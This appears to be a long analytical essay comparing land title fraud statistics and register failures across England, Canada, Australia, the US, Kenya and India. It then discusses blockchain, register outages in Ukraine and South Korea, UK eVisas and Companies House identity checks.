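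The registry stopped 63 fraudulent registrations the next year, down from 86. The drop may not reflect any decline in fraud, because one gang can submit more than 23 applications. After a call to its fraud line, the registry's investigators linked a group of people and companies to 29 applications on properties in London and the South East, and canceled them. The main offender was sentenced to ten years in prison in April 2025. HM Land Registry doesn't give the dates of the cancellations, but if they were all in 2024–25, this group accounted for a third of that year's 86.

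A third figure for 2025–26 comes from a freedom of information request to the registry by the consultancy Novus Strategy. Ahmed (2026), in *Property hijacking prompts need for better homeowner ID verification*, reports that the request returned 55 cases of "property hijacking". Property Industry Eye's *Fraudsters target dozens of homes in title hijack attempts* describes the same 55 as attempts by people posing as owners, so the figure is not a count of stolen houses.

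Neither article explains why the figure is eight lower than the registry's own. The most likely reason is that some of the registry's 63 fell outside the consultancy's definition, which covers attempts to sell, mortgage or transfer a home. A forged mortgage discharge, for example, would be a fraudulent application but wouldn't fit that definition. The registry might instead have counted cases in one figure and applications in the other, but gangs send in dozens of applications, so that would probably have produced a wider gap. The rate is similar either way, at 1.4 per 100,000 using the registry's figure and 1.2 using the consultancy's.

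The choice of denominator matters more. Many of the 4.6 million applications make changes that would be of little use to a thief. Buyers and lenders made about 2.5 million official searches in 2025–26, usually before a purchase, mortgage or lease, which are the deals an impostor wants. The 63 frauds come to 2.6 per 100,000 searches, nearly double the rate per application, which is the kind published.

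### Smaller payments after long delays

HM Land Registry's payments for forgeries are the best evidence of change over time. *Did you know?*, by the law firm Wards, lists 62 fraud and forgery claims in 2008–09, costing just over £5 million. The registry's *Appendices* (2023) list 23 such claims for 2022–23, totalling £2.6 million including costs. The registry then paid 12 claims in 2023–24, four in 2024–25 and five in 2025–26.

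The longer totals are consistent with this. HM Land Registry's *Recovering indemnity payments* (2017) puts the bill for forgeries at around £55 million over ten years, or £5.5 million a year. The average for the four years to March 2026 was £1.3 million a year, even though house prices had risen and each stolen house should have cost the registry more. The drop is too large to be explained by one or two unusual years, although a single case can distort these totals. In 2004 the registry paid £8 million on one claim, more than it paid for all fraud in the four years to March 2026.

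The drop may have occurred because the registry caught more forgeries, conveyancers turned away more impostors, or fewer people attempted fraud. Property Industry Eye's *Property frauds cost Land Registry millions* reports that the registry stopped 279 frauds in the ten years to the end of 2018, about 28 a year. Since then it has stopped about 62 a year. Either better detection or more attempts could explain that rise.

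The registry's success rate cannot be calculated from the 149 frauds it stopped and the nine claims it paid over the last two years. The nine payments mostly concern frauds from earlier years, and nobody knows how many forged entries from the last two years owners have not yet noticed.

Fraudsters sold the Reverend Mike Hall's mortgage-free house in Luton in 2021, and by the time he found out, the new owner had emptied it and started renovating. According to Property Industry Eye, the registry restored his ownership, but it took him years to get the house back.

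HM Land Registry has set aside £33.7 million in its accounts for errors already in the register that nobody has reported. That is about 14 times what it paid on claims of every kind in 2025–26. The provision covers honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the actuaries' extreme scenarios range from £18.8 million to £49.4 million. If a fraudster uses an AI-generated passport to take an owner's house this year, the compensation might not appear in the payment figures until the 2030s.

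New claims are a slightly earlier indicator. The registry received 20 fraud claims in 2022–23, then eight, six and nine in the next three years. The nine claims in 2025–26 were worth £6 million, more than four times the value of the previous year's six, according to HM Land Registry's *Appendices* (2025) and its latest accounts. This could be the start of a rise or the effect of one or two expensive properties.

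In the same four years, the registry paid 44 fraud claims and closed 46 without paying. Some of the 46 may have involved forgery but failed because the claimant had been careless or had lost nothing, and others may not have involved forgery at all. So even the number of paid claims is not a count of the forgeries that reached the register.

The registry recovers some of the money from careless professionals. In one case, a law firm sent the proceeds of a forged sale to a stranger's bank account, and its insurers repaid £275,000. A dishonest firm can lose its insurance cover, so the registry has a better chance of recovering money when the lawyer was only negligent. The registry recovered £112,192 in 2025–26 across all types of claim.

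### Money that never touches the register

Criminals can also steal a buyer's money without forging a deed or posing as an owner. In payment diversion fraud, they pose as the solicitor or estate agent and send the buyer false bank details. Victims reported 143 such cases in property deals to Action Fraud, Britain's fraud reporting center, in the year to March 2025, with losses of £11.7 million, according to HM Land Registry. The registry paid out less than £0.4 million for forgeries in the same year.

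The two sums are not strictly comparable, since one is what victims reported losing and the other is compensation for older frauds. Still, the nearly thirtyfold gap suggests that payment diversion is now the bigger threat to an English buyer. A register can't prevent it, because the ownership records are correct throughout.

The split also means nobody has a complete total. Peter Gatenby of Novus Strategy told Ahmed that the registry sees suspicious applications and Action Fraud sees diverted payments, but nobody separately tracks forged identity documents or false certificates from conveyancers. An impostor whom a conveyancer turns away may not appear in any figure.

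### Two counts from British Columbia

British Columbia looks the safest in the table. Greater Vancouver Realtors' *Are BC home owners protected against title fraud?* repeats a 2021 statement from LTSA that its assurance funds had paid seven claimants for fraud over 20 years and more than 16 million transactions. Two claimants had suffered title fraud, four had suffered mortgage fraud, and one had suffered both.

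*Putting title fraud in perspective* (2008) gives an older, less favorable count of 16 paid claims over 18 years and 15 million transactions. Two concerned ownership and 14 concerned lesser interests, as when a mortgage discharge was forged. This period overlaps the one in the 2021 statement by about seven years, so the counts can't be added. If both counts cover the same kinds of claim, at least nine of the 14 must date from before 2001. Otherwise, the 2021 statement may have left out forged discharges.

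By the 2021 count, England and Wales paid more than five times as many fraud claims per transaction as British Columbia. Most of that gap may come from differences in what counts as a transaction. LTSA handled about 800,000 transactions a year on roughly 1.9 million titles, or more than two for every five titles, whereas HM Land Registry receives about one application for every six titles. People in British Columbia may deal in land more often, but LTSA is probably counting smaller steps as transactions.

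Dividing by the number of titles avoids this problem. England and Wales paid 0.41 fraud claims a year per million titles between 2022 and 2026. British Columbia paid 0.18 by its later count and 0.47 by its earlier one, using the 2008 number of titles for both. The rate in England and Wales is therefore more than double British Columbia's by the later count, but slightly lower by the earlier one.

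Seven is also a small number. With the same underlying risk, chance alone could easily have produced anywhere from three to 14 claims in those 20 years. In 2021, LTSA knew of a recent fraud in which an impostor's transfer had gone through, and the fund may not yet have paid for it. LTSA has since warned of more mortgage fraud without giving a number.

### Ontario's missing frauds

The Government of Ontario's *Land Titles Assurance Fund decisions* (2014) lists yearly payments from 2005 to April 2012, which total C$6.67 million for 76 claims, or about C$88,000 per claim. The total covers both fraud and officials' mistakes, and omits claims decided with written reasons. More than a third of the claims, 28, fell in 2007, the year after the province changed its law on fraudulent registrations. The figures don't show whether this was due to a backlog of fraud victims or something unrelated.

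The Government of Ontario's *Land titles assurance fund annual payments* is a longer dataset, covering 1993 to 2017. It too includes payments for both fraud and errors, so it does not by itself give a fraud rate.

Even an accurate count of the fund's fraud payments would miss much of the land fraud. Private title insurers cover many Ontario buyers and lenders, and the fund doesn't reimburse insurers, so a fraud that an insurer settles may never appear in the fund's figures. The fund also now excludes most lenders, so its payments could fall even if fraud rises.

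An insurance investigator's caseload gives some idea of the fraud that doesn't reach the fund. CTV News' *Impersonators posing as homeowners linked to 32 fraud cases* reports that Brian King's firm had received 30 claims in Ontario involving people who impersonated owners or tenants. In six of them, the impostor had listed the house for sale. King's firm saw only the cases that clients sent it, so the true number must be higher, but how much higher is unknown.

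### Two Australian figures without denominators

Western Australian police counted two successful frauds and five failed ones over five years. WA ScamNet says six of the seven involved owners in South Africa who rented out houses in Perth. The police seem to have counted these seven separately from the attempted sale in Falcon, which would make eight. Calculating a rate would require the number of sales or, preferably, the number of rented houses with owners abroad, since nearly all the risk fell on those houses.

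In about 2018, Martin Hoffman, a New South Wales official, said that since 2013 the state had paid A$7.3 million for fraud and A$2.1 million for errors in paper transactions, and nothing for electronic ones. Dowie quotes him in *PEXA calls on Property Industry to Boost Awareness of Cyber Security Risks*. Dowie was an executive at PEXA, which runs Australia's electronic conveyancing platform and so has an interest in these figures.

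The lack of payments for electronic frauds is a good record, but it is weak evidence that electronic conveyancing is safer than paper. The electronic system was young, and if Australian claims take as long to arrive as English ones, a forgery from 2016 might not have led to a payment by 2018. Some of the A$7.3 million probably went to victims of paper frauds committed before 2013, when there was little electronic conveyancing. To compare the two methods fairly, the state would have to group the payments for each method by the year of the fraud, then divide each total by the number of transactions made by that method that year.

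Dowie also describes two frauds on the PEXA platform. Criminals got into members' email accounts, created false users and changed the payment details for a sale, and the members then approved the payments without checking them properly. Most of the money was recovered. Nobody had forged a title, so the total paid by the state's compensation scheme remained at zero.

"Electronic" also means different things in different countries. About 91% of applications to change the English register arrive online, but most of the attached transfers are still signed in ink. Australian conveyancers sign digitally.

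### What American title companies report

The American figures look the most alarming. ALTA (2026) surveyed 245 people in the title insurance industry that spring and found that 59% of firms had seen at least one attempt at owner impersonation in the previous calendar year, up from 28% in its 2024 survey. The share that had seen an attempt in the previous month rose from 19% to 45%.

The rise is too large to be sampling error, which would be about six percentage points either way in 2026 if the sample were random. Neither sample was random, though, and people who have dealt with an impostor are more likely to fill in a survey about impostors. If the true share had stayed at 28%, firms that had seen an attempt would have had to be nearly four times as likely to answer in 2026 as firms that hadn't. A bias that strong is possible, but a real increase in the number of firms noticing attempts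 seems more likely.

Better detection can raise the share of firms that report impostors. In 2026, 94% of firms used more than one tool they considered helpful for detecting fraud. A firm that asks every seller for a video call will discover impostors it would once have missed or dismissed as customers who stopped answering. Because the share counts firms, one person who emails many companies can also raise it several times over, as the supposed owner of the vacant block in Yanchep might have done with ten settlement agents.

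The monthly and yearly answers are also hard to reconcile. If each firm had an independent 19% chance of an attempt every month, about 92% of firms would see one in a year, not the reported 28%. Either the same firms see attempts repeatedly, attempts were rising very fast, or people remember last month better than last year.

This makes it hard to turn the survey into a rate. If the average firm handled 100 closings a month in 2024, a guess that fits the size bands ALTA published, the yearly answer works out to at least 23 attempts per 100,000 closings and the monthly answer to at least 190.

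Figures for paid claims are a little more reliable than those for attempts. In the 2024 survey, 16% of the companies that had seen an attempt reported paying a claim, or 4% to 5% of all companies surveyed. Using the same guess about closings, that is nearly four claims per 100,000 closings. HM Land Registry paid 44 fraud claims over four years in which it handled about 10 million official searches, or 0.4 claims per 100,000 searches. By 2026, a quarter of the American firms that had seen an attempt had paid a claim, and half of those that disclosed their average costs reported more than $100,000.

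So the American rate of paid claims may be eight or nine times the English one. That multiple is unreliable, because an insurer and its agent might both report the same claim and firms with nothing to report may have ignored the survey. But those problems would have to be large for the English rate to be higher.

ALTA's *Latest FBI Cybercrime Report Shows Real Estate Fraud Losses Rising* (2026) cites the FBI's count of 12,368 real estate fraud complaints in 2025, with losses of $275.1 million, up from about $173 million in 2024. The association, whose members sell protection against this kind of fraud, uses these figures in a political argument against removing safeguards from property sales.

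Those losses average about $22,000 per complaint, far less than the price of a house, so most of the complaints must concern smaller losses, such as a deposit or rent paid to a fake landlord. The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints connected with AI, but that total covers all types of online crime. There is no known national count of forged deeds.

### Why a ranking would mislead

The English and American figures measure fraud at different stages. An English impostor usually has to get past an estate agent and at least one conveyancer before an application reaches the registry. If conveyancers turn away nine impostors in ten, the 63 frauds that the registry stopped represent about 630 attempts. The American survey covers title companies, which do much of the work of an English conveyancer, so it includes attempts that an English count would miss.

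Countries also differ in how many easy targets they have. Impostors prefer vacant land and absent owners, so a country with many empty plots and foreign landlords would have more fraud than one with mostly resident owners, even if both kept land records the same way.

Organizations that publish land fraud figures have their own reasons for choosing which ones to use. A land registry wants owners to trust the register, and its headline figure, 0.0019% of applications, makes fraud look negligible. Title insurers and identity-checking firms gain customers when people worry about fraud. These incentives don't make the figures false, but they make a registry more likely to publish a rate per application and an insurers' association more likely to publish the share of firms that have seen a fraud.

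### Comparing the two systems in one place

A fairer test would compare title registration and deed recording in the same place, with the same criminals, notaries and house prices. Massachusetts and Minnesota would be suitable because owners there can register their titles, while most land stays under deed recording. Cook County, Illinois, also kept both kinds of record for most of the twentieth century. There is no known published fraud count comparing the two systems in any of these places.

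Such a study would face two problems. The first is that fraud is rare. If insurers pay four claims per 100,000 closings, a county with 50,000 closings a year would see about two. If a tenth of its land were registered, and registration had no effect on fraud, researchers would expect one fraud on registered land every five years. They would need records from many counties over a decade or more.

Selection can also distort comparisons of fraud rates between land with and without registered title. Owners often register land because its title is doubtful or because they are developing a large site, so registered plots may differ from their neighbors in ways that attract or deter impostors. Ontario has the reverse problem. It has moved nearly all its land into title registration, and the properties still under deed recording often have defects that made them hard to convert. A fraud rate for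 those properties would be a poor guide to deed recording in general.

For now, the figures support a few limited conclusions. Forged entries cost the public funds of England and British Columbia very little, with fewer than one paid claim per 100,000 applications or transactions in every recent count. This conclusion is about as certain as any here, though claims can take years to arrive. English payments for forgery have also fallen by about three quarters since the decade before 2017.

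Impersonation is probably more common per sale in the United States than in England, though the evidence is a voluntary survey and a guess about the number of closings. It is much less clear that deed recording is the reason, since conveyancers, absent owners and vacant land could each explain part of the gap. England's register is decisive, so even a forged transfer takes effect, yet the registry pays only a handful of claims a year. This is evidence against the fear that a decisive register must lead to widespread forgery.

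These counts don't record how forgers made the documents, so they can't show how much AI has contributed. A registry could begin to find out by noting the date of each forged application, the date somebody noticed the fraud, and how the impostor passed the identity check.

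## How official registers fail

Those counts concern outsiders who tried to get a false document past a registry or a title company. A register can also go wrong because a surveyor makes a mistake, a criminal gets hold of a conveyancer's password, an official gives away land that was never available, or a fire destroys the servers. Such failures are a serious objection to relying on registers. A false entry in an authoritative register deceives every buyer, lender and tax office that looks up the property, whereas a forged deed deceives only the people who see it, and the real owner may lose the house.

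A false entry in an official register can mislead everyone who relies on it, but having a single record also makes repair easier. A registrar who finds a false entry can correct it once for everyone who checks afterward, whereas nobody can recall every copy of a forged deed. So it matters how often false entries get in and how long they stay.

### Two plans for one strip of land

A private company has run the land register in New South Wales since 2017 under a 35-year contract, overseen by a government regulator. The company registers about 11,000 plans a year showing the boundaries of plots. The Audit Office of NSW's *Regulation of the land titles registry* reports that when the regulator rechecked some of these plans between 2017 and 2023, about 1.5% of those picked at random contained a critical error, meaning one that could seriously affect somebody else. Among plans picked because they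 looked risky, the figure was 4.6%.

A register can contain errors that a forgery check would not catch, because the documents are genuine. Suppose a surveyor in Sydney draws Ruth's back boundary two meters too far out, so the register includes the same strip of land in both her plot and her neighbor Priya's. Neither woman notices, because each looks only at her own plan, and Priya builds a garage on the strip. Years later Ruth tries to sell to Daniel, but his surveyor compares the two plans and the sale stops. Ruth or Priya will have to give up land she thought she owned, perhaps after a court case, and the state may owe compensation.

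If the 1.5% rate holds for all 11,000 plans, about 165 plans with critical errors enter the register each year. The regulator rechecks about 172 plans a year and finds about six critical errors, so most of the others will stay hidden until somebody uses the plan for a sale or a new survey nearby. The random sample probably included fewer than ten bad plans, so the true rate could easily be half or double 1.5%.

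Even at half that rate, critical errors in these plans would be hundreds of times as common as the frauds that HM Land Registry stops, which number 1.9 per 100,000 applications. The two figures come from different countries and count different things, and an owner usually loses a strip of land to a wrong boundary, not a house. Still, honest mistakes probably put more false information into land registers than forgers do.

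Audits work fairly well against common mistakes. The regulator found critical errors three times as often when it chose risky plans as when it chose plans at random, and the share of plans that break the rules has fallen since 2017. But the company's contract sets no specific target for how well it examines plans, which limits the regulator's power to penalize poor work. Random audits are nearly useless against fraud. At the English rate of fraud, an auditor who checked 1,000 applications would have about a 2% chance of finding a fraudulent one.

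### Someone else's login

In one of the frauds on PEXA, the Australian conveyancing platform, hackers needed only a conveyancer's email account to get in. In 2018 they used the account to reset the Melbourne conveyancer's PEXA password, according to iTnews' *PEXA beefs up security controls after home sale fraud*. They added themselves as a new user on the conveyancer's PEXA account, opened the payment schedule for a family's house sale and replaced the bank details with their own. The conveyancer signed the schedule again, using a physical USB key and a PIN, without noticing the change. The hackers got A$250,000, and the family could not pay for the house they had already bought.

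The theft did not alter the ownership records, but the hackers also did it without the USB key. They only needed permission to edit a draft, because the conveyancer then added a genuine signature without noticing the false account number. Changing the buyer's name in a draft transfer would rely on the same oversight, though a conveyancer is more likely to notice a wrong name than a wrong number.

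In one of two changes made within days, PEXA kept new users inactive until it enabled them itself, so a hacker could no longer create a working login alone. This form of two-person approval depends on how well the second person checks. If PEXA staff confirmed a new user by emailing the conveyancer, hackers who controlled the mailbox could send the confirmation themselves.

PEXA also began to show the date and time of the last change to the payment schedule and the name of the user who made it. Because it showed only the latest change, a colleague's harmless edit could conceal a thief's earlier one. An append-only log is better because it records every change and nobody can delete an entry, including the people who run the system. But the log prevents a theft only if somebody reads it before signing, though it can still help the police afterward.

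Requiring a second person in the conveyancer's office to approve the payment would have the same weakness, because that person would see the same schedule with the same false account number. The second check is much more useful if the screen highlights what has changed since the last signature, or if the second person phones the client.

Conveyancers in Western Australia had asked PEXA and the banks to compare the name on each payment with the name on the account electronically, as bank tellers used to do when conveyancers deposited checks. PEXA replied that conveyancers should check the account details themselves. The conveyancers' proposal was better, because the bank's record of who owned the account did not come from the hackers.

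Some months earlier, criminals had broken into two Queensland law firms by posing as new clients and sending staff to a fake document-sharing service that collected their passwords. Generative AI makes messages like these easier to write. A registry that has stopped accepting paper may still be exposed to forgery through its users' email. The New South Wales auditor found that neither the regulator nor the company had a clearly defined responsibility for meeting the state's cyber security policy, although the state counts the land register among its "crown jewel" computer systems.

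### The president's beach plot

Officials don't need to steal access to a register, because they already have it. In 1989 Kenya's Commissioner of Lands allotted a beachfront plot at Nyali, in Mombasa, to Daniel arap Moi, then the president. The Court of Appeal of Kenya described the problems with the allotment in *Dina Management Limited v County Government of Mombasa & 5 others* (2021). Official records showed the land as an open space, which people crossed to reach the sea. The government could produce no application from Moi and no approved plan of the plot. The commissioner also granted the land outright, although the law allowed only leases of up to 100 years on town plots.

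Moi's title passed to a company, and in 2006 Dina Management bought the plot and became its third registered owner. The local council approved work on the boundary wall as late as 2011. In September 2017 the county government, which had replaced the council, knocked the wall down and flattened the plot to reopen the way to the beach.

Dina Management sued over beach land and lost in three courts. *Dina Management Limited v County Government of Mombasa & 5 others*, a summary by Kenya's anti-corruption commission (EACC), gives the Supreme Court's 2023 reasoning. The court held that a land title is "an end product of a process", so if officials broke the law when they first issued it, no later buyer can rely on it. The judges added that beach land is always attractive and that the company should have been more careful.

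An earlier Kenyan statute protected such buyers by making a certificate of title conclusive unless its owner had taken part in a fraud. The Supreme Court of Kenya's *Harcharan Singh Sehmi & Another Vs Tarabana Co Ltd & 5 Others* notes that the 2012 act makes the certificate only "prima facie evidence", which a court accepts until somebody disproves it. Anyone can now challenge a title that an earlier owner got "illegally, unprocedurally or through a corrupt scheme", even if the present owner did nothing wrong. This makes Kenya's register somewhat more like the files of a Virginia clerk.

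In the *Sehmi* case, a family had held a lease on a plot in Nairobi since 1968 and had applied to extend it before it ran out in 2001. While they waited, the land office issued a second title to the same plot, under a new register number, to a company, Rospatech, which sold the plot to another company, Tarabana. In 2014 the family was evicted, and Tarabana was building shops and homes. According to the Supreme Court of Kenya's media summary (2025), someone other than the Commissioner of Lands had allotted the plot to Rospatech. In April 2025 the court ordered the registrar to cancel Tarabana's title and gave the company six months to demolish its building. Tarabana later asked the court to review the judgment, so those orders may not be final.

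If registration cured every defect, an official could turn a public beach into private land for good by making one entry and waiting for the first honest buyer. The Kenyan rule prevents this, but it also removes much of the protection a register is meant to give buyers. The law firm CMS argues that the *Dina* decision changes the principles of the Torrens system and worries both buyers and banks. *A bona fide purchaser is not shielded*, a note by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes a buyer who searched the register, found the seller's name there and paid, but could not keep the property.

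A careful buyer in Kenya now has to trace a title back to the first allotment, as Daniel's settlement agent does in Richmond. Even that may fail if the land office's own papers are missing.

In *Telposta Pension Scheme Trustees Registered Vs Intercountries Importers and Exporters Limited* (2026), the Supreme Court of Kenya agreed to decide whether the rule also applies to someone who buys land at auction after a borrower defaults. If it does, land that once belonged to the state will be worth less to lenders as security.

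The courts corrected the entry for the Nyali plot, but it took 34 years and the loss fell on a company that had bought the land 17 years after the allotment. Making correction easier would carry its own risk, since an impostor could pose as the wronged owner. It would have been better to stop the entry in 1989. The law already required an approved plan from a different authority, but the commissioner issued the title without one. Approval by two people works only if the second can block the entry and does not depend on the first, and few officials meet those conditions when the land is for the president.

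Public notice might have done more, because people who walk across a plot every day can object to a false claim without knowing anything about the papers. The Court of Appeal observed that nobody had told the people who used the beach that the land was about to become private. South Australia's land office advertised applications in 1858 so that people could object.

### India's dead landowners

India uses deed recording, as Virginia does. In 2019 the state of Bihar tried to make its records more reliable by telling registration offices to refuse a sale unless the state's land revenue records listed the property under the seller's own name. The rule would have made it harder to sell somebody else's land, but it would also have stopped honest heirs from selling land still listed under an ancestor's name. The Supreme Court of India struck it down in *Samiullah v. State of Bihar and Others*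 (2025), partly because the revenue records were so outdated. A lawyer for the challengers said that 80% of the entries were still in the names of the present owners' ancestors.

The judges also criticized the existing system, noting that buyers must search through 30 or more years of deeds and that property disputes make up an estimated 66% of India's civil cases. They asked whether registration should become conclusive proof of ownership, but warned that if a paper record is wrong, a digital copy "will simply perpetuate the flaw".

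A law that made the entries conclusive would perpetuate their flaws and could also deprive rightful owners of their land. Today a family in Bihar can show a court that the grandfather named in the records died long ago and that they inherited his field. If the entry decided who owned the field, a cousin who got his own name into the records first might be able to keep it. Before the entries could become conclusive, officials would have to visit each plot, hear rival claims and settle them. The judges cited a survey in the old Madras Presidency that investigated one class of land grants so thoroughly that people came to rely on its register as conclusive proof. They called a reform of this kind today a colossal challenge.

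### What a blockchain can prove

The Indian judges hoped blockchain might help, and asked the country's Law Commission to study it. A blockchain is a log that can only be added to, with identical copies on many computers. Each new batch of entries includes the previous batch's hash, the same kind of number that digital signatures use.

Suppose the first entry records that Ruth bought her house, and that entry's hash is 4821. The software writes 4821 into the second entry, then writes the second entry's hash into the third, and so on. Years later a corrupt clerk replaces Ruth's name with his own. The first entry's hash is now 9377, which does not match the 4821 in the second entry. He could recalculate every hash from there to the end of the log, but banks and other land offices have copies of the old version, and anyone who compares them will see the difference. This protects past entries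 very well, as long as the clerk's office does not control all the copies.

A blockchain's computers can't check whether a new entry is true. They can check that the instruction came from somebody with the right cryptographic key, and that the seller is the owner in the latest entry. The second check would stop Ruth from selling the same house twice, but a central register does that already. Kenya's Commissioner of Lands would have had a valid key in 1989, so he could have put Moi's name on the beach plot, and every computer would have kept a copy of the unlawful grant. A blockchain would also have accepted the payment schedule that the Melbourne conveyancer signed.

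Not being able to change old entries can be a problem when one of them is wrong. Suppose a thief copies the key from Ruth's phone and transfers the house to himself. A new entry can give the house back, but only if somebody has the power to add it without the thief's key. In practice this would be a registrar or a court, so people would still have to trust an official, and criminals could still try to deceive or bribe one.

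A land office can get most of a blockchain's protection without using one. It could keep its own log with linked hashes and publish the latest hash in a newspaper every evening. If anybody altered an old entry, the log would no longer match the published hash. A shared ledger makes more sense when several agencies keep overlapping records and don't trust each other. The Indian judges suggested combining maps, surveys and revenue records on such a ledger, but somebody would still have to decide which record was right when they disagreed.

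### Thirty-two days without a property register

Linked hashes expose tampering, but they can't restore access to a register. On 19 December 2024 hackers attacked the state registers of Ukraine, whose justice ministry manages about 60 databases. The Record, a cyber security news site, reports that investigators suspected Russian military intelligence. The ministry suspended the property register. *Ukraine* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that people could not buy, sell or take a long lease on real estate, and that most deals stopped.

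On 22 December an official told The Kyiv Independent that everything should be back within two weeks (*Full restoration of state registries expected within weeks*, 2024). The Justice Ministry announced the return of the last critical registers on 20 January, 32 days after the Russian cyberattack. The first three to reopen included those for powers of attorney and inheritance, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack*. Interfax-Ukraine reported that even after the property register restarted, notaries had limited access to it while staff updated the data.

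Fraudsters can take advantage of a register outage, because people go back to judging paper documents. During Ukraine's outage, offices recorded births, marriages and deaths by hand and entered them later. Someone could forge a paper record dated during the outage and slip it into the backlog, since the register would have no entry from that day to contradict it. Ukraine's justice ministry required notaries' work from the outage to be entered in the first reopened registers within five business days, which gave forgers little time. Stopping property sales altogether was hard on people who needed to move, but it was probably the safest choice for land.

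South Korea lost far more systems to an accident on 26 September 2025, when a battery fire broke out at a government data center in Daejeon. According to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025), contractors were moving aging batteries off the server floor as a precaution. The Korea Times (2025) reported that 647 systems went offline, including 436 that the public used, and the government later raised the total to 709. The fire directly damaged 96 core systems, which the government expected to take up to a month to recover, according to Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*.

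After five weeks, all 40 of the top-priority systems were working again but 78 others were not, according to The Asia Business Daily. The last system came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire, according to the newspaper's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The data center's director said there had been no significant loss of data. His statement and the long delay suggest that the government had copies of most records but too few spare computers set up to run the systems that used them.

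Independent copies are the obvious remedy, but a registry needs more than one kind. A copy that updates minute by minute with the live register stays current, but it also repeats a hacker's deletions. Staff can protect another copy by disconnecting it from the network and locking it away, but it will go out of date. The company in New South Wales records 900,000 changes to titles a year, so a week-old copy would lack about 17,000 of them. Staff could recover those from a separate log of changes if they had kept it somewhere else.

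Copies also help expose an attack that is harder to notice, in which somebody alters a few entries and leaves the system running. Comparing the live register with last month's copy would show every difference. Each one should match an application, though the comparison can't show whether that application was fraudulent.

During an outage, buyers could use a recent copy of the register to look up who owned a house when the copy was made. They could not safely complete a purchase with it, because the copy could not record the official search that a buyer's conveyancer relies on, or show any search that somebody else had made since.

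## Which other records could work this way

Even with these weaknesses, a land register makes most forged deeds useless. The same design is likely to work well for records of visas, company directors or stored metal only where four conditions hold. One body must have the authority to decide the fact being recorded, and only a few known parties should be able to change the record. People who rely on the record must be able to check it when they need to, and the office should be able to ask somebody already on record before it makes a change.

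### Why the conditions matter

A body is competent if the law lets it settle the fact and it is in a position to know. HM Land Registry, for example, makes Daniel the owner by entering his name. Without such a body, an office can only file what people claim, as a Virginia clerk does. If two bodies can settle the same fact, a fraudster can go to the one that hasn't heard about the earlier deal.

A record is easier to protect when few people can change it, because a fraudster needs to deceive only one of them. An office that knows its users can also block a user and check that person's other filings.

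Someone who can't query the register when they have to decide will fall back on a document. The person checking has to reach the register by a route the other party doesn't control, since a screenshot of it can be forged too.

Contacting the person already on record can stop a forgery that has fooled everyone else. The owners of the £360,000 bungalow stopped its transfer without looking at any document. But this check works only if the person can be reached and would lose something if the forgery succeeded, and it can't be used for a brand-new entry because no one is on record yet.

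The competent body is the hardest of these to provide. A government can add a website or email alerts later, but a registrar is no use if no office can know the fact being registered.

### Immigration status in Britain

Many migrants in Britain used to prove their status with a plastic residence permit. Computer Weekly's *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system* (2026) reports that millions of immigration documents expired on 31 December 2024 and that an online record called an eVisa replaced them. *Digital Status Crisis* (2025), by the migrants' rights campaign group the3million, estimates that about ten million people rely on eVisas.

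Migrants log in to a government website, generate a nine-character share code and give it to an employer or landlord, who uses it to see their status online. This check doesn't use a physical permit, so even a perfect fake card is useless. An impostor can still present somebody else's code, so the employer has to compare the photograph on the screen with the person who turns up for work. Morgan Lewis' *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules* (2026) describes draft guidance that puts more emphasis on this comparison from October 2026. Employers may still check some documents by hand, including British passports, so those remain worth forging.

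The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, is clearly the competent body, but an eVisa, unlike an entry in the land register, is legally only evidence of status. If the website wrongly shows that a visa has expired, the holder still has the right to stay but usually has no other proof that anyone will accept. The law also automatically extends some people's right to stay while they wait for a decision. The Home Office did not give them digital proof of this, which caused them difficulty. In 2025 the Court of Appeal overturned a ruling that not providing it was unlawful, according to Solicitors Journal's *Secretary of State succeeds in section 3C leave documentation challenge*.

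Mistakes in eVisas are common. The Home Office corrected 64,778 eVisa errors reported through its web form between September 2025 and May 2026, according to the3million's *eVisa Problems* (2026). At that pace it would correct about 86,000 a year, or one for every 116 holders. The share of holders affected could be higher or lower, because some people may have reported several errors and others may not have reported theirs.

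Errors left a refugee who had survived trafficking unable to claim benefits for six months and another vulnerable adult for nine, Computer Weekly reports. In August 2026 the system confused Nadia Webb with her twin sister and left her stranded in Spain, according to Sky TG24's *Visto elettronico, scambiata per la gemella resta bloccata in Spagna* (2026).

Letting only a few people change a record protects it from fraudsters but can make it slow to correct. This happened with Helios, a border database the Home Office introduced in October 2024. Under the previous system, a dedicated team fixed errors in real time. With Helios, only the owner of the original data could fix them, and staff had no dedicated way to report mistakes. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office did not have a temporary reporting system until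 more than a year later, according to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. In the meantime, wrong information led border staff to detain people for extra checks.

The Home Office could easily ask migrants before it changes their records, because it usually has their contact details. In one case it had told a man in writing that he could stay indefinitely and return from trips abroad of up to two years. He had lived in Britain for 32 years when he went on a short holiday, and the Home Office withdrew his eVisa without notice and refused the airline permission to bring him back. It apparently believed that an old deportation order still applied and that it had sent the letter by mistake. *Court quashes refusal of authority to carry notice* (2025), by No5 Chambers, whose barristers represented him,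 reports that the High Court quashed both decisions in December 2025.

HM Land Registry has no stake in whether Ruth or Daniel owns a house, but the Home Office enforces immigration law against the people in its register. Those people therefore need advance notice to protect them from the Home Office as well as from impostors.

### Companies and their directors

Companies House, the UK's company registry, long accepted filings without checking who the named people were. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, and existing ones had up to a year to do so. Salvador (2026) reports in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements by 11 November 2026. Companies House (2026) reports in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* that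 the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. That is roughly one correction for every 160 of the 12 million appointments verified.

Companies House can decide whether a company exists, because registration creates the company. It can't decide who runs the company in the same way, because the company appoints its own directors and then reports them to Companies House. An identity check can show that a director is a real person, but not that the shareholders chose that person. Such a check would not have helped in the Ontario dispute over Froom's house, because his former wife signed in her own name.

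Still, the check should deter fraud, because a dishonest director now has to put a real identity on record or get a false one past the check. Companies House has also started imposing penalties, and the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions in September.

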